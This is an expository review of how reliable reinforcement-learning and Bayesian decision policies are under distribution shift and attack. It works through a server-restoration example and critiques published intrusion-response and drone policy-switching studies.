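# Reliability of learned decision policies under distribution shift, attack and misspecified reward

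## What is a learned decision policy, and what would make one reliable?

A learned decision policy is a rule that a machine acquires from data, simulation or trial and error and uses to choose actions. Nobody writes this rule line by line, as an engineer would for a thermostat, so its designers find out what it does mostly by running it rather than by reading it. Researchers have trained such policies to respond to network intrusions, to hover helicopters and to drive simulated cars.

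The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Some designers add Bayesian inference, a procedure for revising probabilities as evidence arrives, and several claim that their hybrid systems adapt to threats absent from training. That would be valuable in network defence, where attackers keep changing their methods, and in aviation or medicine. But a learned policy can fail because conditions change, because an adversary interferes, or because the reward omits something the designers care about. Judging the claim requires fairly exact definitions of a policy, a belief and reliability.

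### States, observations and rewards

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

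A policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. Training aims at the largest expected return, where the return G adds up the rewards and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and her co-authors point out that the expected discounted sum of rewards equals the expected total reward in a process that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. A γ of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a process that runs for about a hundred steps on average. If a problem is stated in costs rather than rewards, the policy minimises their expected discounted sum.

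A network defender rarely knows the state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2023) treats partial observability as a reasonable assumption for both attackers and defenders. A partially observable Markov decision process includes a set of observations and the probability of each one in each state. A policy that reacted only to the latest observation would do the same thing in every situation that looked the same. To avoid this, the system maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a correctly computed belief retains everything in the history that is relevant to choosing an action. The system therefore needs an estimator to maintain the belief and a policy that maps beliefs to actions.

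The theory assumes that the belief is computed from "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. If the model is wrong, more evidence can make the belief more confident without making it more accurate.

### Whether to restore a server

Suppose a defender looks after one server and must decide every hour whether to restore it from a clean copy. The defender cannot see whether the server is compromised or clean. The prior probability of compromise, before any evidence from this hour, is 0.05. An intrusion detector raises an alert with probability 0.8 if the server is compromised and 0.1 if it is clean. Restoring the server incurs a loss of 5, and leaving a compromise unattended incurs a loss of 20.

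If the defender believes with probability b that the server is compromised, waiting has an expected loss of 20b and restoring has an expected loss of 5, so restoring is better when b exceeds 0.25. At the prior of 0.05, the expected loss from waiting is only 1, so the defender should wait.

Now an alert fires. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(compromised | alert) = P(alert | compromised) × P(compromised) / P(alert)

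The denominator is the total probability of an alert, whether the server is compromised or clean, which is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.135. The belief rises to 0.04 / 0.135, or about 0.30, which is above 0.25, so the defender restores. In 1,000 such hours, the server is compromised in 50, and 40 of those produce an alert. It is clean in the other 950, and 95 of those also produce an alert. Only 40 of the 135 alerts therefore come from a real compromise, but restoring is still right because a missed compromise is four times as bad as a restoration.

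An hour with no alert also changes the belief, lowering it to 0.01 / 0.865, or about 0.012. If an existing compromise persists and a clean server again has a 0.05 chance of compromise in the next hour, the belief rises to 0.061 before any new observation. An alert in that hour then raises it to 0.34. In each full belief update, the system first predicts how the state may have changed, then corrects that prediction using the new observation.

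*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) studies a fuller version of this problem. Its architecture, TOLERANCE, runs copies of a service on several machines. Each machine is healthy, compromised or crashed, and has a controller that turns intrusion alerts into a belief about whether the machine is compromised. Hammar and Stadler proved that, under five assumptions, the best policy is again to restore a machine when the belief reaches a threshold. If the system also restores machines on a fixed schedule, the threshold rises as the next scheduled restoration approaches. One assumption is that intrusions make high-priority alerts more likely. They accept that this may not always hold. Without it, the threshold rule can still do well but is no longer guaranteed to be the best policy.

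In the small example, we can calculate the rule directly. A reinforcement learner would have to learn it from the costs it experienced, and the rule it learned would depend on the alert rates in its training environment.

### What can change after training

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, locate a distribution shift in the mechanisms that generate a policy's experience. A shift in dynamics means that the same action in the same state leads to different results:

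P(s′ | s, a) in training ≠ P(s′ | s, a) in use

A shift in observations means that the same state looks different:

P(o | s) in training ≠ P(o | s) in use

An opponent who changes behaviour needs separate treatment. In a Markov game, the model that Palmer and colleagues recommend for scenarios with more than one agent, the attacker has actions and rewards of its own. Let μ(u | s) be the probability that the attacker takes action u in state s. The chance of an alert is then an average over what the attacker might do:

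P(o | s) = Σ μ(u | s) × P(o | s, u), summed over the attacker's actions u

A change in μ alters the alert rate even though the detector works exactly as before. To the defender, this can look like an ordinary observation shift. According to Wibowo and colleagues, the classification depends on whether one models the interaction from a single agent's side or jointly. In practice, an opponent differs from a failing sensor because it may adapt its behavior to the policy.

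These shifts affect the server example in different ways. In every row below, the policy restores the server after an alert, waits otherwise, and still computes a belief of 0.30.

| What changed | Correct belief after an alert | Missed compromises per 1,000 hours | Average hourly cost of acting on alerts | Average hourly cost of never restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 10 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
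| Dynamics: a new software flaw raises the compromise rate to 0.15 | 0.59 | 30 | 1.625 | 3.00 |
| Observations: a detector update raises the false-alarm rate to 0.3 | 0.12 | 10 | 1.825 | 1.00 |
| Opponent: quieter tools cut the detection rate to 0.3 | 0.14 | 35 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The old rule is still right after the dynamics shift, though failures triple. After either of the other two shifts, the defender would do better to ignore single alerts, but nothing in the policy's own calculation shows this.

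Shifts can also mask each other. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent whose probability of starting on the left falls from 0.7 to 0.3 while its camera becomes mirrored, so it still observes "left" 70% of the time. On the server, if the compromise rate triples to 0.15 while quieter tools cut the detection rate to one in three, alerts still fire in 13.5% of hours, and the defender's alert count looks normal.

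So calling a policy "robust to distribution shift" is too vague to be useful unless the shift is specified. The same paper sorts a selection of published studies by what each one varied, and finds none that tested a change in the observation mechanism.

### Average, worst case and rare failure

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. When a claim includes these, "reliability" can still refer to at least three different quantities.

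Average performance is the expected return under the conditions the designers expect, written as a model m₀:

J(π) = E[ G | π, m₀ ]

Reinforcement learning normally maximises expected return, an average that can hide serious failures. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) gives the example of two robot policies with the same average, one of which cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns all the eggs the other 15%.

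Worst-case performance is the lowest expected return over an ambiguity set M, the collection of models of the world that the designers think possible:

W(π) = min E[ G | π, m ], taken over all models m in M

Robust optimisation chooses a policy to maximise this number. The number is hard to interpret without knowing the set M, because almost any policy looks safe when M is narrow and every policy looks hopeless when M is very wide. "Worst case" also has other uses. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) records one in which it means the lowest return the task's interface permits, even if no policy could produce it.

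Rare-failure performance is the probability of an outcome that the designers have defined as a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write it as:

F(π) = E[ c(X, Z) ]

X stands for the starting conditions, Z for every other source of chance, and c equals 1 if the run ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

These measures can each favor a different policy, so calling one policy "the most reliable" depends on a choice of measure. Consider three policies for the server: act on alerts, never restore, and always restore. Acting on alerts has the lowest average cost, at 0.875, compared with 1.00 for never restoring and 5.00 for always restoring. If the detection rate could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, never restoring has the lowest worst-case cost, because its cost stays at 1.00 while the cost of acting on alerts could reach 1.25. Always restoring has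 the lowest probability of an unattended compromise, at zero, compared with 0.01 for acting on alerts and 0.05 for never restoring.

*R2L* (2025) proposes an intermediate measure, maximising the probability that the return exceeds a set threshold. It also mentions conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, as an alternative. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed metrics for variability and risk, both during training and for a finished policy.

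For high-stakes uses, the rare-failure measure should be reported separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents built on language models, leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% can still have a high average. Aviation's target applies directly to rare failures, at one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

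### What counts as a new threat

"Adapts to new threats" is ambiguous as well, because a threat can be new in different respects.

The model already covers some new threats. For example, an intruder might use malware that nobody has catalogued but that triggers the detector about as often as older malware did. The hypothesis "compromised" still applies, so Bayes' rule raises the defender's belief in it to 0.30, and the defender restores the server.

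Other threats lie outside the model, but an existing response still handles them. If an intruder silences the detector entirely, the policy waits indefinitely, because the model doesn't include this kind of compromise and continued silence keeps the belief below 0.02. A scheduled restoration removes the intruder anyway, even though the system has inferred nothing about it. Hammar and Stadler include this safeguard in TOLERANCE by setting a maximum interval between restorations, which applies whatever the belief is.

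The model leaves out the hardest threats, which no available response can fix. If the attacker has altered the clean copy, or controls the system that carries out restorations, restoring achieves nothing. Hammar and Stadler exclude such a case by assuming that the attacker can reach the service copies but never the protected domain where the controllers run. This assumption is reasonable, but their results don't support conclusions about attacks that violate it.

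An experiment with unfamiliar malware that triggers the usual alerts therefore supports a claim about threats the model includes, but gives no reason to expect success against the other two.

### Why high stakes make this harder

A bad policy in a video game only forces a restart, but in other settings one error can outweigh a long record of success. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which a single at-fault accident cancels the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worse than no car if its probability of causing an accident is above one in 100 million per mile, however well it drives on average. Some errors also put the policy in a state it can never leave, so further learning cannot undo them.

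High stakes also limit trial and error, which is how reinforcement learning ordinarily improves a policy. In the helicopter experiments in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), a very poor starting policy crashed in nearly every episode and averaged a reward of about −108,500, while a near-optimal policy hovered without failures and averaged about −13,900. A hospital or an airline cannot accept thousands of failures while a policy improves, so training moves to simulators or past records, which differ from the real conditions the policy will face.

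Failures can also be too rare to learn from. Uesato and colleagues used 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The finished policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Running it for another 300,000 would produce roughly three falls, too few to work out which starting positions cause them. A test of 10,000 episodes would most likely record no falls, and *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) warns of "false optimism" from inaccurate estimates in such settings.

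## How are reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference combined to adapt to new threats?

A trained policy can adapt to a new threat only if some part of the system keeps changing after training ends. In most systems that combine reinforcement learning with Bayesian inference, the inference makes those changes. It may update a belief about the current state, a model of how the world behaves, or an estimate of which policy works best. The parts that stay fixed limit which threats the system can adapt to.

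Bayesian inference can also be used only during training. Nesti Lopes (2021), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Methods for Network Intrusion Prevention*, used it to learn intrusion-prevention policies from less data. This doesn't by itself give the trained policy anything to update when attackers change their methods. The five designs below all update something during use.

### Acting on a belief about the hidden state

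The simplest hybrid works like the defender in the server example. Before use, the designers obtain the transition function T, the probability of each observation in each state, and a policy that maps beliefs to actions. During use, only the belief changes. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a), summed over the states s

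The sum makes the prediction and the other terms correct it, as in the server example.

The designers find the policy by solving a Bellman equation, which relates the cost of a situation to the costs of the situations that may follow. For beliefs, it reads:

J(b) = min over a of [ c(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) J(b′) ], summed over the observations o

Here J(b) is the lowest achievable expected cost from belief b, and c(b, a) is the expected immediate cost of action a. Because the equation averages over future observations, it accounts for the value of the information an action reveals. A scan that repairs nothing can still be worth running if its result would change the next decision.

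In large networks, updating the belief exactly and computing the policy are both too slow. Eight servers that can each be clean or compromised have 256 joint states, and the work in an exact belief update grows with the square of that number. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a particle filter, which keeps a sample of possible states, moves each one forward using the model, and resamples in favour of those that best explain the latest alerts. The share of the sample in a given state approximates its probability. The paper also solves for the policy at only a limited set of beliefs. With eight servers and probabilities restricted to 0, ½ and 1, that set contains 32,896 beliefs.

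This design can react to a single observation and needs no experiments on the live system, because the designers have already worked out what each alert implies. That is a considerable advantage where mistakes have serious consequences. But the transition function, alert rates and policy are fixed, so the system cannot detect a change such as the detector update in the server example.

### Learning how the world behaves

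A Bayes-adaptive decision process treats the dynamics as unknown too. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version, which adds a table of counts φ to the state. The entry φ(s, a, s′) records how often action a in state s has led to state s′, starting from counts that the designers choose as a prior. Each observed transition adds one to a single entry, and the estimated dynamics follow from the totals:

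φ(s, a, s′) ← φ(s, a, s′) + 1

estimated T(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) / Σ φ(s, a, x), summed over all states x

Suppose a forensic check at the end of every hour shows whether the server was compromised. The defender starts with prior counts of 1 compromise and 19 clean hours, which give an estimated compromise rate of 0.05 per hour. If 3 of the next 10 hours that began clean end in a compromise, the counts become 4 and 26, and the estimate rises to 0.13. Prior counts of 5 and 95 also give a rate of 0.05, but the same 10 hours would raise it only to 0.07, because larger prior counts need much more evidence to change the estimate.

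The policy depends on the counts as well as the state, through another Bellman equation:

V(s, φ) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ (estimated T(s, a, s′)) V(s′, φ′) ], summed over the next states s′

The updated counts φ′ appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so the value of an action includes the value of what the system would learn from it. A policy that solves this equation explores whenever the expected gain from learning exceeds the reward lost by exploring, with no separate rule for when to do so. It also achieves the highest expected return of any policy, averaged over the environments in the prior, which gives this design the strongest theoretical justification of those discussed here.

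The equation can rarely be solved. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put the number of combinations of state and counts reachable after t steps at |S|ᵗ, where |S| is the number of states. For the eight servers, that is nearly 17 million after three steps.

Posterior sampling, which Strens proposed in 2000, is an approximation that takes less computation. The system draws one complete set of transition probabilities from its current belief, computes the best policy for those probabilities, and follows it for an episode. It then updates the counts and draws again. While the counts are small, successive draws differ widely, so the system tries different behaviours. As evidence accumulates, the draws and the resulting policies converge.

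According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, Osband and co-authors provided the first regret bound for this method in 2013. Regret is how much less reward a system earns than it would with the best policy for its true environment. The bound is on Bayesian regret, which averages this loss over environments drawn from the prior, so it guarantees little about any single environment to which the prior assigns very low probability. A capable attacker has a strong incentive to create such an environment.

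The harm from a poor prior is easiest to see in a simpler problem with two actions and two candidate models. Liu and Li showed that if the prior gives the true model a small probability p, regret over T steps is at most of order √(T/p). Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.001 makes this bound ten times larger. At p = 0 there is no bound, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

The lists of states and actions stay fixed during use, as does the reward function in the basic version. The system also assumes that the true transition probabilities never change, so it adapts slowly when they do. Suppose there have been 50 compromises in 1,000 hours, and the real compromise rate then triples to 0.15. Another 100 hours, with 15 compromises, would raise the estimate only from 0.05 to about 0.06, because the older data outweigh the new.

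### Switching among trained policies

Another approach looks for the policy that currently works, without trying to identify the threat. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, apply it to drones that must avoid moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies their sensor readings. They train one ordinary policy and four robust ones. For the robust policies, a simulated adversary contributes 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of every action during training. A switching rule then chooses among the five policies during use.

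The rule is a form of Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. For each policy, the system keeps a success score S and a failure score F. If all success rates were equally likely at the start, the belief about a policy's success rate is a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, whose mean is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2). The system draws one possible success rate from each policy's distribution, uses the policy with the highest draw, and updates its score. The system rarely chooses a policy with a poor record, but it chooses one with a short record fairly often because that policy's distribution is wide.

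If old and new evidence count equally, the switching rule has the same trouble with change as the transition counts. Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, multiply the old scores by a discount λ between 0 and 1 before adding the latest result r, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Policy just used: S ← λS + r and F ← λF + (1 − r)

Every other policy: S ← λS and F ← λF

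They discount the unused policies too, which widens the beliefs about them and gives each one another chance of being selected. An earlier method discounted only the policy in use, so it had difficulty detecting when a neglected policy improved while the current one kept performing steadily.

Panda and Guo set λ to 0.8, so the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. These weights add up to less than 5, however long the system runs.

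For example, a system might have a library of two policies, A and B. It tries B twice, succeeding the first time and failing the second, and then uses A successfully eight times in a row. The attacker then changes tactics, and A fails three times.

| | All evidence counts equally | Discount of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for A after eight successes | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Chance of choosing B next | 5% | 14% |
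| Mean for A after three failures | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Chance of choosing B next | 24% | 52% |

The mean for B stays close to 0.50 throughout. With the discount, A's mean falls below B's after three failures. Without it, A would have to fail nine times in a row. The six extra failures matter a great deal if each one is a near miss between two aircraft.

The discount also makes the system choose the worse policy more often when nothing changes. Suppose A never fails. If all evidence counts equally, the chance of choosing B gradually falls towards zero. With a discount of 0.8, B's old record fades and A's can never exceed the weight of five successes, so after a long run with A the chance of choosing B is still one in seven. A single unlucky failure would then lower the mean for A from 0.86 to 0.71.

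One of Panda and Guo's theoretical claims is that the probability of selecting the best policy approaches 1 during a sufficiently long period of unchanging attacks. This cannot happen with a fixed discount of 0.8, because the beliefs then carry the weight of at most five trials and never become narrow enough.

Other guarantees for Thompson sampling are sounder but easy to read too much into. When success rates never change, regret over T trials with K policies grows no faster than about √(KT ln T), so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Qi, Wang and Zhu, 2023) proves a bound of order √(TB), apart from logarithmic factors, for rates that change abruptly B times. The proof uses Gaussian distributions in place of Beta distributions and sets the discount to 1 − √(B/T), so designers would need to know in advance how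 often the threat will change. The formula gives a discount of 0.8 for a threat that changes every 25 trials and 0.99 for one that changes every 10,000.

The bound also contains a constant larger than e²⁵ (about 72 billion), so it describes how regret grows over extremely long runs but gives no useful limit on regret in realistic ones.

The regret bound is less clear for the Beta version that Panda and Guo use. Qi and colleagues report that Raj and Kalyani derived none for it, only the probability of choosing the worse of two policies. Panda and Guo nevertheless give a bound of order √(KMT log T) for M changes, which they take from a 2018 paper on a related problem.

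Even a perfect regret guarantee only compares the system with the best policy in the library. If every policy crashes the drone, the regret is zero. Panda and Guo assume that at least one policy copes fairly well with the new attack. Their success signal has the same weakness. They measure how far the attack shifts each policy's estimates of future reward, then score each policy by dividing the smallest shift in the library by that policy's own shift. The least disturbed policy always gets the best score, even if the attack has disturbed all of them badly.

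Still, switching is attractive because it needs no model of the attacker, only a usable signal of success or failure. It also lets engineers test every policy beforehand, because the policies themselves stay fixed during use and only the scores and the choice of policy change.

### Preparing for the worst case among the remaining models

A system that samples a model or a policy sometimes acts on an optimistic guess. A more cautious system optimises against the worst model it still considers plausible, and becomes less cautious as it rules models out with new evidence.

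The designers begin with an ambiguity set M₀, a prior over the models in it, and a robust policy for the whole set. After each observation, the system performs three steps:

P(m | all data) ∝ P(new observation | m, earlier data) × P(m | earlier data)

M = the smallest set of models whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95

π = the policy with the highest worst-case return W(π) over M

The symbol ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1. The last step uses a worst-case version of the Bellman equation.

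In the server example, never restoring was the robust choice when the detection rate could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose the defender then stages 100 harmless intrusions and the detector catches 76. If all rates in the range were equally likely at the start, about 95% of the probability now lies between 0.68 and 0.8. The worst-case cost of acting on alerts falls to about 0.97, just below the 1.00 for never restoring, so acting on alerts becomes the robust policy.

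Without the staged intrusions, the set of models would shrink much more slowly, because an undetected intrusion normally leaves no record of the miss. Some models may never be distinguishable. For example, a higher compromise rate and a lower detection rate can mask each other. More alert data cannot reveal shifts that do this, so a robust policy must continue to allow for the possibility that both occurred and the possibility that neither did.

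The main advantage is that protection is greatest when the system has the least evidence, whereas a fixed robust policy stays just as cautious as evidence accumulates. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the non-Bayesian methods then available for handling model errors were either very conservative or computationally infeasible. Shrinking the uncertainty set makes the policy less conservative, but recomputing the policy each time may require even more computation.

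If the true model is in M, the policy is guaranteed to achieve at least the calculated worst-case return on average. But the 95% probability that M contains the true model depends on the prior and applies to each moment separately, so the chance of excluding the true model at some point in a long run can be higher than 5%. The set M₀ stays fixed, so the calculation never includes a threat outside it. If the world changes, the system may already have discarded the model that now applies.

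### Updating a model and looking a few steps ahead

A system can work out its response when the model changes instead of storing one for every possible model. In Hammar and colleagues' method, the designers first compute a base policy and estimate its long-run cost. During use, the system tracks a belief about the hidden state with a particle filter. When the network changes, the system updates the model with new measurements and uses simulations to improve on the base policy without retraining it.

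If θ stands for the model's unknown parameters, such as its alert rates, the Bayesian update is:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) × P(θ)

The system then considers each available action, simulates what could follow if the base policy made all the later decisions, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost:

chosen action = argmin over a of [ c(b, a) + γ × (average simulated cost of the base policy from b′) ]

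This procedure is called rollout. The equation shows the version with one-step lookahead, and longer versions optimise several decisions before switching to the base policy. Each simulation stops after a set number of steps and adds the stored estimate of the remaining cost.

Suppose the server's detector has just received a software update. The engineers start with a weak prior for the new false-alarm rate, equivalent to one alert in 10 clean hours. Over the next 190 hours that forensic checks confirm as clean, the detector raises 59 alerts. The estimated false-alarm rate becomes (1 + 59)/(10 + 190), or 0.3, and the probability that the server is compromised given an alert is now only 0.12.

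The base policy would still restore the server after every alert, at a cost of 5. Rollout compares this with waiting, which has an expected immediate cost of 2.5, plus about 0.9 for the risk of leaving an intruder in place for the next hour. The total of 3.4 is lower than 5, so the system waits. Rollout finds the better action even though its simulations use the outdated base policy for every later decision.

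Hammar and colleagues prove that rollout never does worse than the base policy if the estimate of the base policy's cost is exact. If the estimate is approximate, they prove that the gap between rollout and the best possible policy is at most 2γˡ/(1 − γ) times the error in the estimate, where l is the number of steps of lookahead. With γ at 0.99 and one step of lookahead, the multiplier is 198. A small error could therefore allow a large loss, although rollout may do much better in practice.

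All these comparisons use the updated model, so it has to be reasonably accurate. For their testbed, Hammar and colleagues estimated the alert rates from 24,386 measurements taken 30 seconds apart, or about eight and a half days of data. They used observed frequencies, and mention Bayesian learning as another standard way to update the model. Looking ahead takes seconds, but collecting enough data to describe a new threat can take far longer.

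The base policy, the costs and the model's basic structure stay fixed unless engineers change them. The method also assumes that the attacker follows a fixed strategy, so the model needs another update if that strategy changes. For attackers who respond to the defence, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) combines rollout with adaptive conjectures, which are working assumptions about the game, revised as it proceeds.

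Rollout is probably the most practical of these designs for a network whose engineers know when something has changed, because they can add a new service or connection directly to the model and the next decision reflects it.

### Which new threats each design can handle

In principle, the five designs can handle the three kinds of new threat as follows:

| Design | Threat fits the model | Outside the model, but an existing response works | No available response works |
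|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a belief | Yes, at once | Only by luck | No |
| Bayes-adaptive process or posterior sampling | Yes, after enough observed transitions | Only if its effects appear as transitions between known states | No |
| Thompson sampling over policies | Yes, if a policy in the library works | Yes, if the system can see which policies fail | No |
| Shrinking ambiguity set | Yes, while the set includes the true model | Only if existing precautions happen to cover it | No |
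| Model updating and rollout | Yes, once the model reflects the change | Only after engineers add it to the model | No |

Thompson sampling seems best suited to handling threats outside the model, because it can discover that a policy works without a model of why it works. However, it depends on failures being visible. If an intruder disabled the detector and stole data unnoticed, the current policy would look successful, and nothing would prompt the system to switch.

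All of the designs can choose only from actions that engineers have supplied. If an attacker has corrupted the copy used to restore a server, engineers must add a new action, such as rebuilding the machine from a trusted source. Rollout can evaluate that action as soon as the model includes it, whereas a switching system first needs a policy that uses it.

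## What do published systems that claim to adapt actually show?

In published tests, two recent systems coped with changes that were mostly within a range their designers had prepared for. One is a drone navigator that switches among trained policies, and the other is a network defender that keeps revising its model of the attacker. These results are narrower than the claims that the systems adapt to attacks or conditions they have not met before. The designers also chose the attacks themselves, and neither test involved a working aircraft or a live network.

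An adaptive system usually differs from its competitors in many ways besides adapting, so beating them is weak evidence of what the adaptation contributed. Comparing the system with a copy that has its adaptive part switched off gives better evidence.

### A drone that switches among policies

Panda and Guo claim that a simulated drone can adapt to unseen attacks on its observations without retraining if it chooses among five policies by discounted Thompson sampling. They call this behaviour "antifragile", meaning that the system improves under attack instead of only surviving it. The drone has to reach a fixed goal, and it receives the position and velocity of the nearest moving obstacle by radio. The chosen policy sets three parameters of a path planner, which treats the route like a fluid flowing around the obstacles.

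The success signal comes from the critics, neural networks trained alongside the policies to estimate future reward. For each policy k, Panda and Guo calculate:

d_k = W₁(ordinary critic's values on clean observations, critic k's values on attacked observations)

p_k = c × d_min / d_k

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the values in one set must move to match the other set. If an attack lowers every estimate by 2, the distance is 2. d_min is the smallest distance in the library, c is a constant, and p_k is the probability that the system records a success for policy k.

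This calculation needs the clean observations. The researchers have them in simulation because they add the attack themselves, but a drone under a real attack receives only the falsified observations. A second, trustworthy sensor could provide clean observations for comparison, but a drone with such a sensor could often navigate by it instead.

*Meta Policy Switching*, the revised and retitled version of Panda and Guo's paper, describes the attacks behind this signal as "self-induced". The system applies a simulated attack to an observation and measures how far each policy's estimates move. A drone could do this in flight, but it would be measuring the effect of the simulated attack, not a real one. If someone had already shifted the drone's reported position, the observations with and without the simulated attack would both contain that error.

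The printed algorithm is even further removed from what happens to the drone. It decides whether a policy succeeded by a random draw with probability p_k, so the switcher learns from these draws rather than from whether the drone collides or passes safely.

The signal can also favour the wrong policy, because it compares every policy's values with those of the ordinary critic. Suppose the ordinary critic estimates a future reward of 10 on clean observations and 8 under attack. A robust policy's critic estimates 7 in both cases, because training against an adversary lowers its estimates. The attack does not change the robust policy's estimate, but its distance from the ordinary critic's clean estimate is 3, while the ordinary policy's is 2. With c at 0.9, the robust policy gets a success probability of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.9.

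Finally, the switcher carries very little of its preparation into a test. Panda and Guo prepare it in stages, starting with 800 steps at one attack strength and then raising the strength by 0.5 at a time, up to 2.5. But with a discount of 0.8, any result keeps only about 1% of its weight after 20 more draws. If the later stages are even roughly as long as the first, results from the weaker attacks have almost no weight by the end, and the switcher's estimates depend mainly on its last few draws at the greatest strength.

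### How new the test attacks were

Panda and Guo prepared the switcher with one kind of attack and tested it with two others:

| | Frank-Wolfe attack | Projected-gradient attack | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Preparing the switcher | Test | Test |
| What it changes | All the policy's inputs | All the policy's inputs | The drone's own position |
| How it picks the change | Follows the policy's gradient | Follows the policy's gradient | Draws it at random from a narrow range |
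| Size | 0.5 to 2.5 | 2.0 and 2.5 when comparing switching rules | 0.04 to 0.06 distance units |

The first two attacks are close relatives. Both start with a small change δ to the observation and repeatedly adjust it to make the policy perform worse, while keeping every input within ε of its true value. In their usual forms, the adjustments are:

Frank-Wolfe: δ ← (1 − w)δ + wε × sign(g)

Projected gradient: δ ← δ + η × sign(g), then cut back any part of δ outside the range −ε to ε

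Here g is the gradient of the attacker's objective, which gives the direction to change each input, and w and η control the step size. If the gradient for an input stays positive, both methods push that input towards +ε. They may take different routes and finish in different places when the gradient changes sign, but they search the same set of possible changes.

Passing the projected-gradient test therefore shows that the preparation carries over to a similar attack of similar strength. This is useful because a defence can be tuned so closely to one attack that a slightly different one defeats it. But it is weak evidence about new threats, and Panda and Guo rate this attack as only a "low" departure from what the system has encountered.

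They rate the position bias as a high departure, and it does differ in kind, because it ignores the policy's gradient and imitates satellite navigation spoofing meant to lure the drone off course. But the bias is small. The drone has a protection radius of 1.5 units and flies roughly 13 units from start to goal, so an average bias of 0.05 is a thirtieth of the radius and less than half a per cent of the journey. Unless the errors build up over time, a competent pilot with the same faulty reading would hardly notice.

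Two of the comparison methods nevertheless earned notably lower rewards in this test, which Panda and Guo attribute to the methods' fixed countermeasures. Part of the gap may be unrelated to spoofing, since policies trained for the worst case tend to lose some performance in ordinary flight.

The tests did go beyond training in one way. Panda and Guo trained the individual policies with a single moving obstacle and tested them with several. A drone that still finds its way has coped with a real change in conditions, but its success is due to the policies and the path planner as much as to the switching.

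### What the drone results support

Panda and Guo report that average reward under projected-gradient attack was about 50% higher with switching. The number of conflict-free flights was about 5% higher than with adversarial training, which trains a single policy on attacked observations, and about 10% higher than with a robust method in which an adversary sometimes takes control during training.

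The first figure sounds the most impressive but is the hardest to interpret, because a percentage change in reward depends on where the designers put zero. Going from −100 to −50 is a 50% improvement, but if every flight earned an extra 400 points, the same gain would be from 300 to 350, or 17%. The reward also combines path length with safety, and Panda and Guo attribute the gain particularly to shorter paths.

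The number of conflict-free flights is closer to what an aviation authority would care about, and the advantage on that measure is small. Each test covered 100 episodes. If two policies both had a true success rate of 80%, their success counts over separate batches of 100 flights would differ by five or more about two times in five by chance. Panda and Guo call the lead over adversarial training marginal and note that adversarial training gave a more consistent number of conflicts.

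That comparison also favored switching, because the adversarially trained policy was trained on attacks of strength 1.0, while the switcher was prepared for strengths up to 2.5. Adversarial training at 2.5 might have closed the gap, or it might have made the policy too cautious to fly well.

Panda and Guo came closer to isolating the effect of adaptation by replacing the switching rule, discounted Thompson sampling, with the undiscounted version and with two other standard rules for choosing among uncertain options. Overall reward did not differ significantly, though the discounted version produced more conflict-free paths at attack strengths of 2.0 and 2.5. The choice of rule therefore had little effect on reward but may have had some effect on safety.

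Panda and Guo compared their method with an ordinary policy and three separately trained robust ones, but not with the best single policy in their own library, used for the whole flight. That simpler baseline could have done about as well, because one policy led at almost every attack strength. By their own measure, the policy trained with a 30% adversary was the least disturbed at low attack strength and from 1.5 to 2.5, while the one trained with a 20% adversary did better at 1.0. The results therefore support using this library of policies in this simulator, but they give much less reason to think that switching between policies is what helped.

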